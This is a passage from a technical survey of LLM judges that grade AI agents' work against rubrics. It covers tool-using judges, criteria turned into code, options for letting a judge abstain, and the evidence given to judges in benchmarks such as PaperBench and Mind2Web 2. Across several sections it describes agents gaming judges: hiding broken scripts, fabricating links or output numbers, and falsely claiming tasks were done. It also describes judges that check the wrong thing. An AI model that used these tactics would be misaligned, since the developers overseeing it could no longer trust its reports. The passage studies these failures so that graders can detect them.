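| Task and prompt | Ordinary judge | With tools |
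|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Contest programming, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH problems, detailed prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On factual answers, the detailed prompt helped almost as much as the tools. For this test, the researchers changed one to three names, numbers or dates in answers by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's training probably covered many of the original facts, so it could recall them when prompted. Search should help more with recent facts, such as last quarter's growth in a regional market, but the test included none that recent.

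The large gain on programming has a different explanation. In each pair, the correct solution came from the original dataset and the faulty one from GPT-4. Ordinary judges preferred the faulty solution more often than not, perhaps because of its style, and running the code largely overcame this preference.

The tools did not help on every task. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the ordinary judge with the detailed prompt beat all of them. On simple programming tasks, where ordinary judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code tool added noise.

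The researchers also looked at 30 errors on general chat and safety questions. In nine cases, the judge had used the wrong tool. Sometimes it fact-checked two answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18 of the 30 cases, the ordinary judge made the same error without tools.

Giving GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the three-step procedure brought no clear improvement, and GPT-4o often stopped following the required output format. Current models use tools much more reliably, so this problem is probably less common now. Checking a response can still take many searches, since the system allows three per claim by default, or 60 for a response with 20 claims.

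### Training a judge to run code

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write and run Python code as they judge. Their system, TIR-Judge, reasons about the responses, writes a short program and reads its output. It can do this up to three times before it gives a verdict.

One task asked for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals, with the letter "o" at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 in the first response and 60 in the second. The program also found lower-case letters in the second, so TIR-Judge chose the first. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, counted by reading, found only 23 and 20, and chose the second.

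During training, the judge received this reward:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right verdict, error-free code, correct format} \\ 0.1 & \text{right verdict, but a code or format error} \\ 0 & \text{wrong verdict} \end{cases}$$

The reward for a correct verdict also fell to 0.1 if the judge ran code more than three times. On safety and general chat questions, the judge earned the full reward only if it did not use the tool, which discouraged needless calls.

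The table shows results on PPE and IFBench. PPE mixes academic questions, code and instruction following, while IFBench covers only instruction following. The judge scored each response separately and was correct if it gave the better response a higher score.

| Judge | PPE | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with code tool | 56.7% | 27.1% |
| TIR-Judge, trained from Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 66.8% |
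| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with code tool | 67.1% | 53.0% |

Access to code helped Gemini but made the untrained Qwen judge much worse. Qwen's 27.1% accuracy is well below chance, perhaps because tied scores counted as errors. Syntax errors affected only about 5% of its code, so they probably explain little of the drop.

Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code execution, to separate the effect of the tool from that of training. The judge with code execution did better on reasoning and instruction following but slightly worse on chat and safety.

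TIR-Judge needed about 26,000 training pairs, but once trained it took no longer than the other judges in the comparison. This was partly because the researchers had favoured examples with short reasoning and few tool calls.

A judge could already check the letter-counting criterion from the response, which contained every letter. Code helped the judge count accurately but gave it no new facts. On the factual questions in RewardBench 2, another benchmark for judges, TIR-Judge scored 64.8%, compared with 82.9% for GPT-4.1 judging without the tool. A judge that has learned to run code may still not be able to tell whether the memo's growth figure is correct.

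### Searching before the judge sees a response

A developer can also do the searching when writing the rubric. In *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) automated this for questions that need long, researched answers.

The system searches for passages about the question. A language model uses each passage to write new queries, for instance by replacing a name with a broader term or changing a date. The search continues until it finds no new passages or the new queries repeat old ones. The model then extracts single facts of about 10 to 20 words, removes irrelevant ones and merges duplicates. Each remaining fact becomes a criterion, with a weight of 1 if it is vital and 0.5 if it is merely useful.

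Search-Gen-V, a small model with 4 billion parameters, then grades the answers. For each paragraph, it rates every fact as fully supported, partly supported or not supported. The answer as a whole gets the best rating that any of its paragraphs received for that fact. Grading is quick because Search-Gen-V does not search the web itself.

The researchers trained it to imitate verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured how well its verdicts on new answers matched Gemini's. The table gives the F1 scores.

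| Verifier | New questions | Long research reports | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Search-Gen-V | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Training brought the small model close to one almost 60 times its size. On short answers, however, a simple exact-match program scored 0.82, better than any of the three models. Using Search-Gen-V to recheck only the answers the program rejected raised the score to 0.94, but the untrained model did almost as well (0.93).

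These scores measure agreement with Gemini, which can also be wrong. The experiment shows that a small model can apply a list of facts reasonably well, but not how much the list helped, because every model in the comparison had the same one.

The main drawback is the time needed to write the rubric, which took one to two hours per question. That time is worth spending only if a developer will grade many answers to the same question. An answer can also get full marks despite false claims that no criterion mentions, as with the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

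### Turning criteria into programs

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, replaced the judge with Python functions. A language model translated each criterion into a function once, and that function then scored every response. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three versions of the functions: one in plain Python, one that used two popular text-processing libraries, and one that used a wider set of text tools. This produced nine sets of programs for each benchmark.

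The researchers counted how often each method scored the better of two responses higher.

| Method | Health advice (HealthBench) | Arguments (ArgQuality) | General answers (HelpSteer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B, written rubric | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of the nine programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |

The fastest programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, compared with 1.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B. They were also easier to inspect, since a developer can see why a program awarded each point.

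The last row overstates the accuracy a developer could expect from the programs, because it shows the best of nine results on each benchmark, and a developer would have to choose a program before knowing how it performs. On ArgQuality, the comparison with the written rubric also depends on how the judge applies the rubric. Qwen3-14B reached 90% with the same rubric when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10 instead of marking it met or unmet. On health advice, the nine programs scored between 40% and 53%, so even the best was close to chance.

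The program that Claude wrote for HealthBench's "Accuracy" criterion shows what a translation can lose. Suppose a user asks for the usual daily dose of vitamin D, and the response is "According to NIH guidelines, most adults need 15 micrograms a day." The program would apply these checks, among others:

| Intended quality | What the program looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable caution | No phrases such as "guaranteed to" or "100% effective" | 3 of 3 |
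| Factual grounding | Enough phrases such as "according to", "guidelines" and "NIH" | 3 of 3 |
| Consistency | No pairs of opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous" | 3 of 3 |
| No invented certainty | No phrases such as "guaranteed cure" | 2 of 2 |

Two further checks cover harmful requests and emergency symptoms. Neither applies here, but the response still gets a point because the request is harmless. The program adds the accuracy points to the points for the other four HealthBench criteria, and the response with the higher total wins.

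The program gives the same score if the response says 150 micrograms instead of 15, because none of its checks compares the dose with a reference. Its check for factual grounding rewards phrases that an answer with an invented source would also contain. Dhole and colleagues warn that models could learn to trigger such checks without meeting the criterion.

Some criteria can be turned into programs that check them reliably. A program can count the memo's words exactly and, with access to the mail server, look for the message to finance. But a program that searches the response for the word "sent" would assume, as a judge does, that the message was sent.

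### When the judge disregards its reference

A judge may not rely on the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and asked judges to grade against the replacements. Judges graded almost as accurately as with the original reference when the replacement matched what they had learned in training, but less accurately when it contradicted that. They could evidently follow the procedure, but gave their training priority over the reference when the two conflicted.

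*Task Matters* (2025) describes the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on the model's disagreements with human graders in a set of 50 examples. The paper's authors suspect that stronger models may be more prone to it, but their evidence comes from a different task.

The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake by following errors planted in expert references. A judge can therefore follow a bad reference or ignore a good one. For example, a judge that learned an early estimate of the market's growth in training may reject the revised figure even when given the statistical release. A developer can test for this with facts that have changed since the judge was trained.

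### Sources that are outdated or do not support the claim

A search tool can also return the early estimate. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about the iPhone 17 Pro's camera, where pages written before the phone's release may look relevant but cannot contain the answer. Their system discards passages whose dates do not fit the question. However, their experiments test whether Search-Gen-V can find the listed facts in an answer, not how often an outdated fact gets onto the list.

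Even a current page may not support the claim that the judge is checking. The fact-checking tool built by Findeis and colleagues relies on a language model to decide whether it does, with no separate check on what the page says. If the model mistakes a page about the national market for evidence about a regional one, the final step receives a false confirmation.

The accuracy of about 80% on long factual answers combines errors in searching, reading and comparing, so it doesn't show how common such misreadings are. Kumar and colleagues' test gives a better idea, because the judges were given the source document and only had to read it. The weakest judge still made many errors.

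### Checks that the judge did not make

A judge with tools can make the same kind of false report as the agents it grades. For example, Farrag's judge, a coding agent, often tested only its own corrected version of the program it was grading.

Some designs make it hard to notice when a tool has tested the wrong thing. In the system by Findeis and colleagues, the code tool may run several tests, but the final step receives only its conclusion, which doesn't show whether the tool tested the right program. TIR-Judge's reward checks that the code ran without errors but not that it tested anything relevant, so a judge could earn the full reward by running a useless program and guessing the correct verdict.

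Turning a criterion into code does not guarantee that it gets checked either. Dhole and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes wrote functions that appeared to use a text-processing library but did little or nothing. On health advice, its programs that used popular libraries were right only 43% of the time. They were also up to 327 times faster than the ordinary judge, so an unusually fast check may not be testing the criterion.

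A developer can catch many of these failures by keeping the judge's transcript. For the criterion "The attached script runs", a program can compare the file the judge ran with the file the agent submitted, and reject the verdict if they differ.

### Side effects on live systems

Checking an outcome can also change it. A judge that runs the memo's script may overwrite the file it was supposed to inspect. If the script sends the memo to finance, running it again sends a second copy, or the first copy if the agent's attempt failed. In the latter case, a later judge might find that copy and wrongly credit the agent.

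Read-only access prevents such changes when the judge only has to look something up, for example in a mailbox or a database. If the judge has to run a script, it needs a copy of the environment where the script can do no harm.

For the AJ-Bench benchmark, Shi and colleagues collected 516 agent runs on 155 tasks. They can replay the final state of each environment, so every judge can start from the same files and records. Judges that could use tools consistently did better than text-only judges. A developer could use the same method to measure a judge's side effects, by comparing the environment before and after the judge has worked in it.

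Web searches are harder to repeat. Shi and colleagues note that unstable connections may affect their results on search tasks. Pages can also change between runs. Saving a copy of each page lets a developer review what the judge read.

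## Letting the judge answer "cannot assess"

A judge that can only answer "met" or "not met" has to pick one even when it cannot tell which is correct. For example, a judge without a mail log may answer "not met" when asked whether the agent sent an email. A developer reading that result can't tell whether the agent failed or the judge lacked the evidence to check, and so doesn't know whether to train the agent further or give the judge access to the mail server.

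The obvious change is to allow a third answer. Anthropic's guide recommends telling the judge to return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information, so that it doesn't make up an answer. The guide doesn't report any test of how well this works. A developer who follows the advice has to decide when the judge may use the new answer and how that answer affects the score.

### How Autorubric scores an abstention

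In *Autorubric*, the third answer is called CANNOT_ASSESS. The default prompt defines it as insufficient evidence and adds "use rarely". The judge must not give this answer when it can make a reasonable inference, and it can accept context, tone or logical implication as satisfying a criterion. These instructions make sense for a criterion about what a memo contains, but they work badly for one about whether the agent sent the email. The closing note supports a reasonable inference that it did, so a judge that follows the prompt closely would probably answer "met".

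The developer chooses one of four strategies for scoring a criterion that the judge could not assess:

- SKIP, the default, drops the criterion and takes its weight out of the total.
- ZERO, as its name suggests, gives the criterion a value of zero and keeps its weight in the total.
- PARTIAL gives part of the credit, which is half in the paper's example.
- FAIL treats the criterion as failed.

Suppose the memo meets the two criteria that a text-only judge can check, worth 3 points, and the judge abstains on the other three, worth 7.

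| Treatment of the 7 points | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP | 3 / 3 | 1.0 |
| ZERO or FAIL | 3 / 10 | 0.3 |
| PARTIAL | (3 + 3.5) / 10 | 0.65 |
| No abstention, assumed compliance | (3 + 7) / 10 | 1.0 |

SKIP gives the same score as assumed compliance here only because the memo met every criterion the judge could check. If the memo had named one risk instead of two, SKIP would give 1/3, or 0.33, and assumed compliance would give 0.8. Using SKIP amounts to assuming that a response does as well on the criteria the judge cannot assess as on the ones it can. That assumption is poorly supported for the memo, because its length is weak evidence of whether the script runs.

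Penalties make the choice harder. Suppose the rubric also deducts 2 points if the memo cites a source that does not exist, and the judge cannot look sources up. SKIP leaves the score at 1.0. ZERO deducts nothing, so the score stays at 0.3. If PARTIAL also counts penalties at half value, it deducts 1 point and the score is 0.55.

The paper does not state how ZERO and FAIL differ on a penalty. If FAIL marks the penalty as "not met", the response loses nothing and FAIL is the same as ZERO. If FAIL applies the penalty, the response loses the full 2 points and scores 0.1. The second reading seems more likely, because a comment in the paper's code describes FAIL as conservative and because the two strategies would otherwise be duplicates. A developer who relies on penalties should first test how FAIL handles them on a small rubric.

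SKIP can also produce odd scores when the judge abstains often. If it abstains on every criterion with a positive weight, the formula starts at 1 and only subtracts penalties. A response can then score 1.0 if the judge applies no penalties, even though the judge has confirmed nothing good about it. If the judge also abstains on every penalty, no criteria remain and the score is 0.

### Reporting how much the judge assessed

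A developer can avoid much of this confusion by reporting each score with the share of the rubric's weight that the judge assessed. The memo would then have a score of 1.0 on 30% of the weight. If $r$ is the score under SKIP and $v$ is the assessed share, and the rubric has no penalties, the true score lies between

$$v\,r \quad \text{and} \quad v\,r + (1-v)$$

provided the judge's other verdicts are right. For the memo, this gives the range from 0.3 to 1.0.

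Suppose a better-equipped judge assesses every criterion for a second memo, which fails only the word limit and scores 0.9. SKIP ranks the first memo higher, even though that memo's true score could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0 and either memo could be better.

Averages over many responses have the same problem. One agent may attach its data files while another only describes them, so the judge abstains more often on the second agent's work. Under SKIP, the two agents' averages then cover different criteria. The developer can compare the agents on the criteria that the judge assessed for both, and also report the share of criteria that the judge assessed for each agent.

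### What each strategy rewards in training

In training, the agent may be able to influence what the judge can assess. Suppose the judge can run the memo's script if the agent attaches it, but cannot open it if the agent only links to a private folder. The judge still abstains on the growth figure and the email, and the memo meets the other two criteria.

| What the agent provides | SKIP | ZERO or FAIL | PARTIAL |
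|---|---|---|---|
| A script that works | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A script that crashes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| A link the judge cannot open | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

Under SKIP, an agent gains 0.4 by hiding a broken script and nothing by showing a working one. Under PARTIAL, it still gains by hiding a broken script, but only 0.1. Under ZERO or FAIL, it gains nothing by hiding a broken script and earns an extra 0.2 by attaching a working one.

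ZERO and FAIL are therefore safer when the agent controls the evidence. Under both, though, an honest agent loses points whenever it cannot prove its work. It may then spend effort on producing evidence instead of the task, which is the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe, or learn to invent the evidence.

None of the strategies gives the agent a reason to send the email, because the judge abstains either way. ZERO gives no credit for false claims, but it also gives none for true ones.

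SKIP also gives the remaining criteria more influence. The word limit accounts for a tenth of the memo's score in the full rubric, but a third when the judge skips the three criteria it cannot assess.

### How often judges abstain

These strategies matter only if judges use the option. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave five judges the option to abstain and counted how often they did. Three were language models from their vendors' faster, cheaper ranges. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each judge graded about 5,000 response-criterion pairs from seven public benchmarks with human labels.

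On 1,225 of these pairs, the five judges could answer MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS. None of them chose CANNOT_ASSESS, although they were wrong on 19% to 30% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

This does not prove that they should have abstained. Most of the pairs came from a chemistry exam, where the criteria typically ask whether a student's answer makes a particular point, and the judge can check this by reading the answer. The rest came from HealthBench, where at least one criterion requires a reply to contain no inaccuracies that could lead to harm. A judge without medical sources has to rely on memory to check this, and every judge still gave a verdict.

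The other 3,778 pairs mostly used rating scales, with "Cannot assess / not applicable" as an extra option. Here the judges did abstain, but on no more than about 1% of the pairs.

| Judge | Abstentions on 3,778 pairs | Of these, on error recovery (25 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 28 | 17 |
| Decider | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 14 |

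Of the 129 abstentions, 80 were on a single criterion for chatbot dialogues, that the system can recover from its errors. The human raters could also answer "not applicable", and did so in 29 of 125 ratings, usually noting that the chatbot had made no error.

Jev's abstentions followed the raters' answers fairly closely. It abstained on all seven dialogues that at least two raters had marked as not applicable, on seven of the eight that only one rater had marked, and on three of the ten that none had. The judges had all the evidence, since they saw the whole dialogue, but the criterion didn't apply.

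Most of Jev's other abstentions were similar. Eight concerned the factual correctness of chatbot replies, most of which contained little to check, such as "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." Only one of the eight, a blog outline that named breweries in an Arkansas town, contained facts that someone could look up. Of all Jev's abstentions, this one is most like the case of the memo's growth figure.

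Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the two options were worded differently. The judges that never chose CANNOT_ASSESS were told to use it rarely, while the rating-scale option also covered criteria that did not apply. The criteria and benchmarks differed too, so the comparison cannot show whether the instruction suppressed abstentions.

Combining "cannot assess" and "not applicable" in one option also causes a scoring problem. SKIP is right for a criterion that does not apply, because the response cannot earn credit for it. But when the judge lacks evidence, the response has still either met the criterion or failed it, and skipping the criterion leaves that result out of the score. A developer who wants to score the two cases differently needs a separate option for each.

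### Abstaining too often or too rarely

A judge that can abstain may do so when it could have answered, or may answer when it should have abstained. The test on CHARM-100, the set of 100 chatbot conversations from *Autorubric*, provides some evidence of both errors.

One of its criteria is how specific the advice in a response is, and the labels mark this as not applicable for nine of the 100 conversations. Gemini-3-Flash chose "not applicable" for six of those nine and wrongly chose it for 10 of the other 91. Under SKIP, each of those 10 wrong abstentions removed 6 of the rubric's 43 points from the total.

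The same judge had no reference for factual accuracy and could answer CANNOT_ASSESS, but it answered "met" or "unmet" for all 100 conversations, including the 13 it got wrong. In those 13, it evidently either did not detect that its knowledge was insufficient or did not treat this as a reason to abstain.

Neither of these studies removed evidence on purpose, so they cannot show how well judges recognise that something is missing. A developer could test this by having the judge grade the same memos with and without the statistical release that contains the growth figure. The judge should abstain only when the release is missing. The figures should come from an invented market so that the judge cannot remember them. The developer needs to report both how often the judge answers without the release and how often it abstains with it, because a judge that always abstains would make no errors of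 the first kind.

### Why low confidence is not enough

A developer could instead turn uncertain verdicts into abstentions. This can work when the judge has the evidence but the evidence is hard to interpret. Rao and Callison-Burch evaluated Jev on 8,392 pairs from the chemistry exam. It was wrong on 46.1% of the pairs where its probability of "met" was close to 50%, and on fewer than 10% of those where the probability was above 90% or below 10%.

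A confidence threshold does not help with the email. A judge whose only information is how often agents' claims are true would report the same probability for every claim, so no threshold could separate true claims from false ones.

Disagreement between judges is also an unreliable signal, because judges often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 of Jev's most confident errors on rating scales and found that the three language models had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Abstaining only when judges disagree would have missed nearly all of these errors.

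A more direct approach is to require the judge to name the passage, log entry or file that settles the criterion, and to abstain if it cannot find one. In the email example, the instruction would also have to exclude the agent's own closing note, which the judge could otherwise cite as evidence.

### Verdicts that the rubric does not determine

Judges also give verdicts when they have all the facts but the rubric doesn't determine the answer. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested this with pairs of responses graded on five criteria. In the main test, the judges saw only which response had done better on each criterion, not the responses themselves. A response won if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to answer "underdetermined". The instructions ruled out weighing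 the criteria or counting how many each response had won.

Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, correctly answered all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then swapped the two responses and reran the test. In 577 cases a model picked the same response both times, always the one that had won more criteria, so these choices matched the rule the instructions had banned. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that depends on a trade-off the judge has not declared.

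Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1-sol had to read the responses itself and the rubric did not say how to handle trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating the trade-off in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

These results may not carry over directly to the email criterion, because these judges lacked a rule for choosing a winner, while a judge of that criterion lacks a fact. The results still suggest that a precise rule for when to abstain could help more than the option to abstain alone. The six models without reasoning had both the option and the rule and still often picked a winner, so a developer also has to test whether the judge follows the rule.

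## How benchmark builders decide: supply evidence, rewrite or drop

When a judge abstains, the developer learns that evidence is missing, but only after grading has begun. Benchmark builders can deal with the problem earlier, while they are writing the rubric. For a criterion that the judge cannot check from the response, they have five choices:

- put the answer in the criterion
- compute the fact with a program and hand it to the judge
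- give the judge a tool
- narrow the criterion to what the text shows
- drop the criterion and say so.

Several benchmark builders have described which option they chose and how well it worked. Their accounts are case reports, since each team worked on its own tasks and few tried more than one option on the same criteria.

### PaperBench: different evidence for code, execution and results

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch by writing the code and a script that reruns the experiments. The builders wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors. Some of the 8,316 criteria check whether the code contains a correct implementation, some check whether an experiment ran, and others check whether the results match the paper.

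When an agent finishes, the builders copy its files to a new machine and run the script there. The judge then receives different evidence for each type of criterion.

| Evidence | Code criteria | Execution criteria | Result criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and the script | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log of the new run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files that the new run produced | No | No | Yes |

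The new run prevents an agent from getting credit for a results file it made up and saved earlier, but the agent can still write code that prints invented numbers. A judge of result criteria could miss this because it does not see the source code.

Starace and colleagues compared their judge, o3-mini, with human graders on attempts at five papers. Its F1 was 0.94 for result criteria, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code, while random guessing scored between 0.45 and 0.48. The judge did worst when it had to decide whether code was correct by reading it, without seeing its output. The missing output may not be the only reason, because the criteria also differ in other ways.

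Grading one attempt costs about $66, and the new run needs a machine with a graphics processor. The builders therefore released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run and keeps only the 3,674 code criteria. The variant needs no graphics processor, and grading costs about $10 per attempt. The builders also expected the cost of the agents' own work on all 20 papers to fall from about $8,000 to about $4,000, because agents that don't run experiments finish sooner.

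The full benchmark shows what the variant leaves out.

| Who did the work | Code criteria | Execution criteria | Result criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, told to work step by step | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best of three human attempts (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

With the same setup, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The correlation between its two scores was 0.48, so Code-Dev scores explain about 23% of the variation in its full scores. These agents date from 2024 and early 2025. Current agents are much better at running and repairing their own code, so their gap is probably smaller.

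Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as less robust and recommend it only for a rough first indication. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) later used a subset of Code-Dev because full grading was expensive, and noted that the variant does not execute code or verify results. Builders who drop criteria should give the reduced version its own name, as Code-Dev has, so that readers do not mistake its scores for those of the full version.

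### Mind2Web 2: a judge that opens the cited page

The 130 tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) require agents to search the live web, for instance for furniture within a budget. Prices and stock change, so an author cannot write the answer into the criterion. Agents must cite a web page for each claim. A language model extracts the claims and links from the answer, then checks whether each cited page supports the claim, using the page's text and a screenshot.

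If a cited page is irrelevant or inaccessible, the judge must answer "not supported", so an agent gains nothing by inventing a link. This rule would be unfair to an honest agent if the website blocked the judge. The builders therefore save a copy of every cited page before grading, and a person replaces any copy that failed because the site blocked automated visits. The copies also preserve prices from around the time the agents answered.

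A human evaluator repeated 720 of the judge's checks and disagreed with 35. The builders re-examined those 35 and found that the evaluator was wrong in 27, the judge was wrong in seven, and the cited sources contradicted each other in one. The judge's seven errors were about 1% of the 720 checks. In four of them, the relevant text was in a collapsed section of the page that the saved copy did not include. The builders re-examined only the disagreements, so the count leaves out any mistake that the judge and the evaluator both made.

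The builders also excluded tasks that this method could not grade reliably. They left out exchange rates, which change too fast, and claims that a judge can check only by combining several pages. They allowed requests for the "cheapest" item or a complete list only if there was a fixed source or answer to check the response against.

Even so, the judge does not check whether the cited page is right. If one source gives the year as 2016 and another as 2017, a claim of 2016 passes. For the memo's growth figure, this method would check only that a cited page gives 8.2%, not that the market grew by that much.

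### SaaSBench: evidence attached to each criterion

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents build complete business applications, such as a community forum. Programs do most of the grading by sending requests to the application, logging in or querying its database. Only 402 of the 18,196 checks use an AI judge. The benchmark's builders reserve it for qualities that a program cannot assess well, such as page layout.

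Each of these criteria specifies the evidence the judge will receive: the code, the application's last HTTP response, or a screenshot and the HTML of a page. For the forum's homepage, the judge awards up to 6 points for features such as a list of topics and a navigation bar. It sees the page itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

Before accepting a task, the builders required the original open-source product to pass the task's tests. This check catches tests that correct software would fail, but not tests so easy that faulty software would pass them too.

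The scoring separates failures by the agent from failures by the judge. If the agent's application does not start, every test that depends on it scores zero, so an agent cannot raise its score by submitting something that doesn't work. If the judge is unavailable, the criterion is excluded from the total, so the outage does not lower the agent's score. A log records how many points the criterion was worth.

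### Verifiers for agents that use a computer

Many computer tasks involve applications that have no checking program. VeriCUA, the verifier by Sun and colleagues, first finds which files, databases and applications on the machine it can inspect. It then writes a rubric and checks each requirement. If the task is to save a note, the rubric requires the right text to be saved, and finding a likely folder doesn't meet that requirement because it only shows where to look.

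When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it marks a requirement as met after one confirmation from a lasting record, such as a file. It marks the requirement as unmet only after finding two separate pieces of contrary evidence, and otherwise leaves it unknown. If unknown requirements prevent a decision on the whole task, it abstains. The table shows how often three methods passed runs that had failed, with VeriCUA's abstentions counted as failures.

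| Test environment | Model judging recorded observations | Checking program written by a model | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of completion. Part of its advantage comes from abstaining, because an abstention can never pass a failed run. But abstaining also leads it to pass fewer successful runs. On OSWorld, it passed 71.3% of them, while the checking programs passed 78.1%.

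The programs sometimes computed the wrong fact. A model wrote each program without first inspecting the application, so some looked for data in the wrong place. Sun and colleagues found this problem particularly on ScienceBoard, which uses specialised scientific software.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) focused on writing rubrics for web agents and found that models often add requirements the user never stated. They also separate criteria that apply only under certain conditions. For example, if a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the verifier uses the screenshots to decide which criterion applies and leaves the other out of the score.

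Their verifier scores the rubric once from the agent's actions alone and again with the relevant screenshots. If the agent claims to have added an item to the basket but the screenshots show an empty basket, the two scores will differ.

On 106 runs labeled by outside annotators, this verifier passed 8% of the failed runs. Two older verifiers, WebJudge and WebVoyager's, passed 40% and 60% with their original models. Switching them to the newer model that Rosset and colleagues used lowered these rates to 26% and 28%, still well above 8%. The new verifier passed only 1% of failures on the team's own 140 runs, but the lead author had refined it on those runs, so 8% is the better estimate. It also failed 31% of the successful runs among the 106, so a developer who used it to measure success would probably underestimate good agents.

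### The five choices applied to the memo

The criterion on the memo's growth figure is worth 3 points, and those on the script and the email are worth 2 each. The table shows how supplying evidence, rewriting or dropping would affect each criterion.

| Choice | Growth figure | Script runs | Email to finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the answer in the criterion | Works if the author can look up the figure | Does not work, because the author has not seen the script | Does not work, because the agent has not acted yet |
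| Compute the fact and hand it to the judge | Works if the company supplied the data | Run the script and pass on the log | Query finance's mailbox and pass on the result |
| Give the judge a tool | Let it search for the figure | Let it run the script in a copy of the environment | Let it read the mailbox |
| Narrow the criterion | "Gives a growth figure and cites a source" | "The code appears to calculate the figures" | "States that the agent emailed the memo" |
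| Drop the criterion | Leaves 7 of 10 points | Leaves 8 of 10 points | Leaves 8 of 10 points |

If the author can look up the figure, putting it in the criterion, along with the allowed rounding, is the cheapest solution.

For the email, a program that checks the mailbox is better than a tool that lets the judge search it. Every run needs the same check, whether finance received a message with the memo attached, and a program does it the same way each time. A judge with access to the mailbox might search under the wrong name or not search at all.

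A tool is more useful when nobody knows in advance where the evidence will be. If agents may take the growth figure from any public source, the judge has to open whatever page the agent cites. In the experiments, search and code tools helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so the developer still has to test the judge with the tool.

Dropping all three criteria would give the memo full marks, as SKIP does, so the developer should again report how much of the original rubric the score covers.

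### The risk of narrowing

Narrowing all three criteria would give the memo the same full marks as assumed compliance, provided that it cites a source, contains plausible code and ends with the usual closing note. But the judge would now be applying the rubric correctly, because the narrowed rubric awards 2 points for saying that the email was sent.

The criterion "cites a source" has a similar weakness, because an invented source can satisfy it as easily as a real one. In one answer from the *Mind2Web 2* tests, OpenAI's web agent Operator gave three fabricated links that resembled pages from the Federal Reserve and Reuters. A text-only judge would have passed that answer on "cites a source", while the benchmark's own judge would try to open the links and find no support.

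Before narrowing a criterion, a developer can imagine the weakest response that would satisfy the new version and ask whether it deserves the points. For the code criterion, this might be a well-organised script that crashes on a missing file. A programmer could still repair and use it, so partial credit is reasonable. For the email criterion, it is a response with a false sentence in the closing note, which is no use to finance.

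A narrowed criterion also needs a name that matches what the judge assessed, such as "plausible implementation" rather than "working code".

### Planted values

A builder can sometimes change the task so that the response contains proof of the action. The builder plants a value that the agent or its software can obtain only by doing the work, then checks the response for that value.

Ren and colleagues use this method to test the forum's search function. Their program creates a topic that contains the word "SearchXyz42", waits for the forum to index it, and then searches for the word. The test passes only if the word appears in the excerpt of a search result. A search page that looks right but only displays fixed examples would fail.

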